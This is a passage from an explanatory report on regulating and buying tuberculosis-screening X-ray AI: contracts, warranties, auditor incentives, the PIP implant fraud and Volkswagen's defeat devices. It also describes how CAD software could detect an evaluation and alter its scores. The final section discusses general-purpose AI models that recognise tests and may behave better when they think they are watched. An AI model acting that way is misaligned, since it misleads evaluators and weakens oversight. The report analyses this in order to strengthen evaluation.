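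IMDRF notes that some regulators may not accept these plans, and that differences between countries may make it harder for one regulator to rely on another's decision. A regulator that relied on the original American clearance has to decide whether its own authorisation covers later versions. The safest rule for a small regulator is to authorise a named version and require the stored-image test before any clinic installs another. The regulator can enforce this rule without the FDA's help if it has legal power over devices.

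### Reporting incidents and suspending use

A health ministry whose regulator has no system for monitoring devices can run a reporting scheme with a one-page form, a phone number and one official who reads the reports. The form should ask for the clinic, the product and version, the threshold, the X-ray machine, what went wrong and what happened to the patient. The clinic should keep the image and the score, because the vendor may not be able to reproduce the fault without them.

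The ministry can use IMDRF's standard codes for device problems and for investigations into their causes instead of inventing its own categories. IMDRF updates the codes every March, and in February 2026 it published a guide to choosing them, written for companies and healthcare providers. Countries that use the same codes can combine their reports. They should also send the reports to the vendor and to the authority that approved the product.

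Staff will notice if the software crashes, but not if it gives a sick person a low score. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that incident reports alone are unlikely to be enough, since people report few problems with medical devices. A tuberculosis programme can look for missed patients by checking whether each newly diagnosed person had an X-ray in the past year that the software didn't flag. Even a good product misses some cases, so one such patient proves little, but several from the same clinic within a month would justify an investigation.

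Somebody also needs the authority to stop using the software. The head of a clinic should be able to do so the same day, and the manager of the national programme should be able to suspend a version in every public clinic. Private clinics might keep using it unless the regulator has legal power to stop them. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends assigning responsibility for monitoring and writing "stop rules". A ministry could require suspension if a clinic is running an unapproved version, if the practice X-rays get different scores, or if the flag rate stays outside its limits for two weeks without an explanation.

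Suspending the software can also harm patients, so the rules should specify what clinics will do without it. If they go back to asking about symptoms, they will miss the many people with tuberculosis who have none. When an update is at fault, reinstalling the previous version with its old threshold is usually better than turning the software off.

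## Contracts and auditors for a buyer who cannot inspect the product

Many of the checks described so far need the vendor's cooperation. The vendor has to announce its updates, keep supporting old versions and let a university run the software on a disconnected computer. A ministry is most likely to get this cooperation if it writes these requirements into the contract before it pays.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The ministry is the principal, which needs a task done, and the vendor is the agent, which does the task and knows more about it. Before the sale, the vendor has hidden information, such as the studies it left out of the brochure. After the sale, it can take hidden actions, such as moving its best engineers to another product or switching clinics to a model that is cheaper to run.

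Good products can disappear from a market when sellers know their quality and buyers don't. The economist George Akerlof explained this in 1970 using second-hand cars, the bad ones being "lemons". Suppose that half of all CAD products are good and worth $100,000 to a ministry, and the other half are bad and worth $20,000. A good one costs $70,000 to supply and a bad one $10,000. A ministry that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $60,000. Vendors of good products would lose money at that price, so they leave, and the ministry ends up with a bad product.

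CAD resembles what economists call a credence good, because the buyer may never learn its quality, whereas the buyer of a bad car soon finds out. If the software gives a low score to a woman with tuberculosis, the clinic sends her home and may not hear of her again. Bad products therefore cause few complaints, and a vendor's reputation may not suffer. A contract can make up for this only if it rewards or penalises things that somebody can observe.

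### Warranties, tests and liability

A warranty that the software is "95% accurate" gives the buyer almost no protection, because the vendor can choose the patients and the meaning of "accurate". A usable warranty specifies the software version, the threshold, the kind of patient, the reference standard, the number of cases and who will run the test.

Suppose the vendor agrees to refund $50,000 if its product fails the local study described earlier, in which it has to flag at least 120 of 138 people with tuberculosis. A product with a true sensitivity of 90% fails about one time in ten, and one with a true sensitivity of 80% fails about 39 times in 40. The warranty therefore costs the vendor about $5,000 on average for the better product and $48,750 for the worse one. A vendor that knows its product is bad will refuse to sign or will raise its price, so the ministry learns something about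 the product's quality before testing anyone.

A warranty works only if the vendor expects the product to be tested. If the ministry has no money for sputum tests, the warranty costs the vendor nothing whether or not the product works, so every vendor will sign. An honest vendor may not know how well its product works in a new country, and will then charge extra for taking the risk. That may still be a good deal for a ministry that can't judge the risk itself.

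The ministry also needs an explicit right to test the software, since a licence can forbid customers to run comparisons or publish the results. The right should extend to any university the ministry names and include access to the score for every X-ray. If the software shows only "positive" or "negative", nobody can try another threshold or notice that scores have shifted.

Liability is harder to use. To win compensation for a patient whose disease the software missed, somebody has to find the patient and show that the software gave a low score and that an earlier diagnosis would have changed the outcome. The vendor can reply that a product with 90% sensitivity is expected to miss one in ten people who have the disease. Specific breaches, such as an unannounced update or a concealed recall, are much easier to prove.

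Even if the ministry wins a claim against the vendor, the vendor may be bankrupt or have no assets in the country. The ministry is safer holding back part of the price until the local study is finished, or requiring a bank guarantee that it can draw on after a failed test.

### Paying for each case found

Paying for results may not protect a buyer who can't judge the product. Suppose the vendor gets $50 for each person with tuberculosis whom the software helps to find, and also sets the threshold. The table uses the earlier South African example of 9,000 people, 180 of whom have tuberculosis, with sputum tests at $13 each.

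| CAD4TB cut-off | People tested | Cases found | Vendor receives | Ministry spends on tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2,740 | 146 | $7,300 | $35,600 |
| 3 | 4,070 | 162 | $8,100 | $52,900 |
| 0 (flags everyone) | 9,000 | 180 | $9,000 | $117,000 |

The vendor earns the most when the software flags everyone, which makes the software pointless. Lowering the cut-off from 12 to 3 earns the vendor $800 more, while the ministry spends about $17,300 more on tests. Even if the ministry sets the cut-off itself, the vendor can still release an update that raises everyone's scores. This can happen without any intent to harm, because a company that picks whichever version brings in more revenue will end up with one that flags more people.

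The ministry can fix this by charging the vendor for tests. Suppose it is willing to spend up to $500 on tests to find one more case, enough for about 38 tests. It could pay the vendor $38 per case and deduct $1 per test. The vendor would then receive about $2,800 at a cut-off of 12 and $2,100 at a cut-off of 3, and would owe the ministry about $2,200 if it flagged everyone. Of these three options, the vendor earns the most at a cut-off of 12, which the ministry also prefers because lowering it to 3 costs about $1,080 in tests for each extra case.

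This contract works only if an independent laboratory counts the tests and the confirmed cases, since its results determine the payment. The vendor would also earn more if tuberculosis became more common, without having improved anything.

The contract also doesn't account for missed cases, which can be found only by testing people the software didn't flag. A bonus for high sensitivity would require those tests, and with a small sample, whether the vendor earns it depends largely on chance. In the earlier example with 350 such tests, a single patient could have decided whether the vendor earned a bonus for reaching 85% sensitivity. Most small programmes would do better to pay a flat licence fee and make part of it conditional on one properly sized test.

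### Terms that an official can check

A buyer can check compliance with some useful contract terms without sputum tests. The contract could require the vendor to give 90 days' notice of an update, provide a copy of the new version for testing, state whether scores will change, and support the old version for at least a year. An official can check whether the notice came and which version is on the clinic's computer. If the software runs on the vendor's servers, the contract should also let clinics resubmit their practice X-rays every week.

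Exit terms are similarly easy to check. The ministry needs to be able to export its X-rays and scores in a standard format, and it should test this in the first month, while the vendor is still eager to please. It should also fix the price in advance for the years after the donor leaves, because by then the clinics will depend on the software and the ministry will have little bargaining power. Software on a clinic's own computer can keep running after the vendor goes out of business if the licence allows it and the program doesn't need to contact the vendor's servers.

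A ban on using the country's X-rays to train new models is much harder to enforce, because the ministry can't see what the vendor does on its own computers. Keeping the images off those computers is more effective.

Several ministries can also buy together. In the earlier example, the sputum tests for a study in clinics cost about $18,000, so ten countries splitting the cost would pay about $1,800 each. A vendor whose product fails the study would lose ten customers, so it has more reason to accept strict terms. The partners need to be able to confirm that every country receives the version they tested. They should also collect the money before the study starts, since each country would prefer to let the others pay and then read the results. But a fault in the product would affect all ten countries, which is a reason to buy from two vendors.

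### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A ministry that can't test a product itself can rely on an auditor, but the auditor has its own interests, and the vendor often chooses and pays it. Sometimes there is no outside auditor, even in rich countries. *Trustworthy AI in Health*, by Colbert, Druga and colleagues, examines Vara, a product used in Germany's breast-screening programme, which invites about 14 million women. The paper reports that the company evaluates its model in-house, without an independent audit trail, and that it helped to fund and write the main study behind its latest certification. Vara is now gathering evidence in Egypt and India.

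The best experiment on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air and water. On paper, an auditor could work for the same factory for only three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports.

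Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a reformed system for two years, and the other 240 kept the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, about $900, which was enough to do the work properly.
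- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Under the old system, factories paid about $480 on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly $800. Some auditors had probably been inventing their measurements. Towards the end of the experiment, the researchers also ran back-checks at factories under the old system. The table shows the share of readings for particles in smoke that fell just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

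| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come only from recruiting more honest auditors.

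About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the reformed group, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reform as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. An auditor paid a fixed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements. An auditor who faced back-checks would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if factories chose their own auditors.

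A ministry could require vendors that want to sell to the country to pay into a fund. It would use the fund to pay a qualified university, chosen by lot, to evaluate each product, and the fee would be the same whether the product passed or failed. A second team would then rerun the software on a random 20% of the X-rays from the evaluation and ask another laboratory to retest some of the sputum samples.

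Suppose a product flags only 110 of 138 cases, and the university changes ten scores to bring the total to 120. The second team has about an 89% chance of picking at least one of the ten altered records (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Rerunning the X-rays costs almost nothing, so the team might as well rerun all of them.

However, conditions in Gujarat were favourable. The state had 42 audit firms in the first year, while a small country may have only one university that can do the work, so choosing evaluators by lot would require a regional pool. Gujarat's regulator could also enforce its rules, and in the year before the study it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories at least once. An honest report on medical software will achieve much less if nobody can stop clinics from using the software.

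### A certified manufacturer that deceived its certifier

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold silicone breast implants in 71 countries. It needed a European certificate and chose the German company TÜV Rheinland to issue it. *Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012), a report by France's device regulator, Afssaps, lists 12 TÜV audits of PIP between 1997 and January 2010. TÜV approved the company's quality system every time. Seven weeks after the last audit, French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with a gel made from materials not intended for medical use, instead of the gel in its approved file.

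PIP gave the auditors extensive paperwork about the approved gel and hid the evidence of the other gel, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). That is the certifier's own account, but French courts did convict PIP and its managers of defrauding TÜV. The regulator also missed the fraud. It inspected PIP in 2001 and didn't return until 2010, a period when it had between five and nine device inspectors for several thousand companies.

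Afssaps, the French regulator, finally acted because reports of ruptured implants were rising, a surgeon raised the alarm and somebody tipped it off. It doubts that a surprise visit would have exposed such a well-organised fraud, and suggests that inspectors compare the raw materials a company buys with the products it makes. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that a French appeal court ruled in 2021 that TÜV should have noticed that PIP hadn't bought enough approved gel for the number of implants it made. The court ordered TÜV to compensate more than 13,000 women.

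Court rulings on certifiers' liability have shifted back and forth. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2017), in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. In 2023, France's highest court overturned all or part of several 2021 appeal judgments and sent the case to another court. The following year, it held that the certifier could be liable because it should have made surprise inspections or followed up warning signs, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*. PIP, the manufacturer, was insolvent. A foreign ministry counting on compensation from a certifier could therefore wait well over a decade and get nothing.

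A software vendor could commit the same fraud by sending one model to the assessor and another to the clinics, but this is easier to detect than fraud with implants. PIP's gel varied so much between batches that investigators would have had to analyse every implant to know what each one contained. Copies of one software version should all be identical, so a clinic can compare the files, or the scores on practice X-rays, with those from the version that the assessor tested. The exceptions are software on the vendor's servers and products that the vendor adapts to each site.

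An auditor can also adapt the method of comparing purchases with products. If a vendor claims to have tested its software on 5,000 patients at a hospital, the hospital's records should show 5,000 sets of images supplied to the vendor.

PIP's failures were easier to notice than missed tuberculosis, because ruptured implants sent women back to their surgeons.

Importing countries were also slow to react. France warned other governments in March 2010, but most European authorities did little until late 2011, largely because they had received no reports of their own. A purchase contract should require the vendor to tell the ministry within days if any country suspends or restricts the product.

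### Products that behave differently under test

According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by installing software in certain diesel cars that detected the tests and turned the pollution controls on fully only during them. The laboratory tests worked correctly each time, but their results didn't reflect normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that the company admitted to installing the software in nearly half a million vehicles.

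DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the investigation began after researchers from West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured emissions from cars in use. Because they measured the exhaust directly, they did not need to understand the software.

If the neural network in a CAD product is fixed, it gives the same X-ray the same score in a test and in a clinic. But the program around it could detect a test from the hospital name stored in the file, or from a thousand images arriving in one night, and change the scores. A vendor that receives the images on its own servers could also pay radiologists to read them during a trial.

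None of the tuberculosis studies described here reports software that behaves differently when it is being tested, and simple precautions make this difficult. The university can run the software offline, give the test files the same format as ordinary ones, and mix them with routine X-rays. After purchase, testing some of the people whom the software didn't flag for tuberculosis serves the same purpose as measuring car emissions on the road.

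### Donors who buy and vendors who decline

When a donor pays, the party that chooses the product may not bear the consequences. Suppose two products each find 90% of cases, but one has a specificity of 68% and the other 56%, about the same as two of the products in the South African comparison. The licence for the less specific product costs $5,000 a year less. In a programme that screens 9,000 people, 180 of whom have tuberculosis, the cheaper product flags about 1,060 more healthy people, and testing them costs about $13,800. If the donor pays for the licence and the ministry pays for the tests, the donor saves $5,000 and the ministry spends almost three times that amount on the extra tests.

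The donor may also judge its project by the number of machines installed or people screened, which are easy to count, and its report won't include the number of people missed. A ministry can reduce the conflict by insisting that one budget cover the licence, the sputum tests and the local study, and by keeping the final decision on the product and threshold.

Donors buy for many countries, so they can demand stricter terms than a single ministry can, and share results between their programmes. They can also pay for independent tests. Canada's government funded the South African comparison of 12 products but had no part in its design or analysis, according to Qin and colleagues.

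Three companies, JLK, RadiSen and VUNO, declined to take part in that comparison, and the paper gives no reasons. In theory, a buyer should be suspicious of a refusal. If testing is cheap and buyers know who refused, the vendor of the best product gains by taking part. Buyers then expect less of the untested products, so the vendor of the best of those gains by joining too, and so on until only the vendor of the worst product stays out.

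A company may refuse to take part because it is busy, has no interest in that market or didn't design its product for those patients. It also risks a poor result, as RADIFY's developer found when its product came last. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a product is bad, but the buyer still has no evidence that it is good.

A ministry can avoid guessing at a vendor's motives by refusing to consider any product that hasn't been through an independent comparison, such as the one FIND ran for WHO. It can offer new vendors a date for the next one. Most invited companies took part in South Africa, so this rule would probably still leave a ministry with choices. A very small country might have less success running its own comparison, which is another reason to buy with neighbours.

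### Overseeing other kinds of AI

Several of the methods for medical software should also work for people who buy or regulate other AI systems, since they too depend on developers who know more than they do. Secret test data prevent a developer from training on the answers, whether the product reads X-rays or writes computer code. An evaluator has less reason to be lenient if its fee and its next job don't depend on the developer. Checking products in use can reveal problems that earlier tests missed, as it did with Volkswagen's cars.

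But tuberculosis software has two advantages that other systems may lack. The first is that a laboratory can often confirm later whether the patient was sick. If an AI system drafts an economic policy or recommends a research programme, it may take years to find out whether the advice was good, and experts may never agree. Auditors would then be comparing one opinion with another, like the physicians who graded notes from Nairobi and often disagreed. Paying for good grades could also backfire, just as paying for each case found could, because a developer could earn more by making its system's answers more persuasive but no more accurate.

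The second advantage is that a fixed image classifier doesn't detect when it is being tested. Some general-purpose models, by contrast, produce text identifying a situation as a likely test. If such a model behaves better in situations it identifies as tests, the results will overstate how safe it is in ordinary use. This would resemble Volkswagen's misleading emissions results, even if no engineer had planned it.

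Evaluators can make their tests look more like ordinary work, but this gets harder as models get better at recognizing tests. They can also examine a random sample of what the model does after release. Sampling should work well for frequent, minor errors, much as it does for missed tuberculosis cases, but it offers far less protection against a rare action that does great harm the first time.
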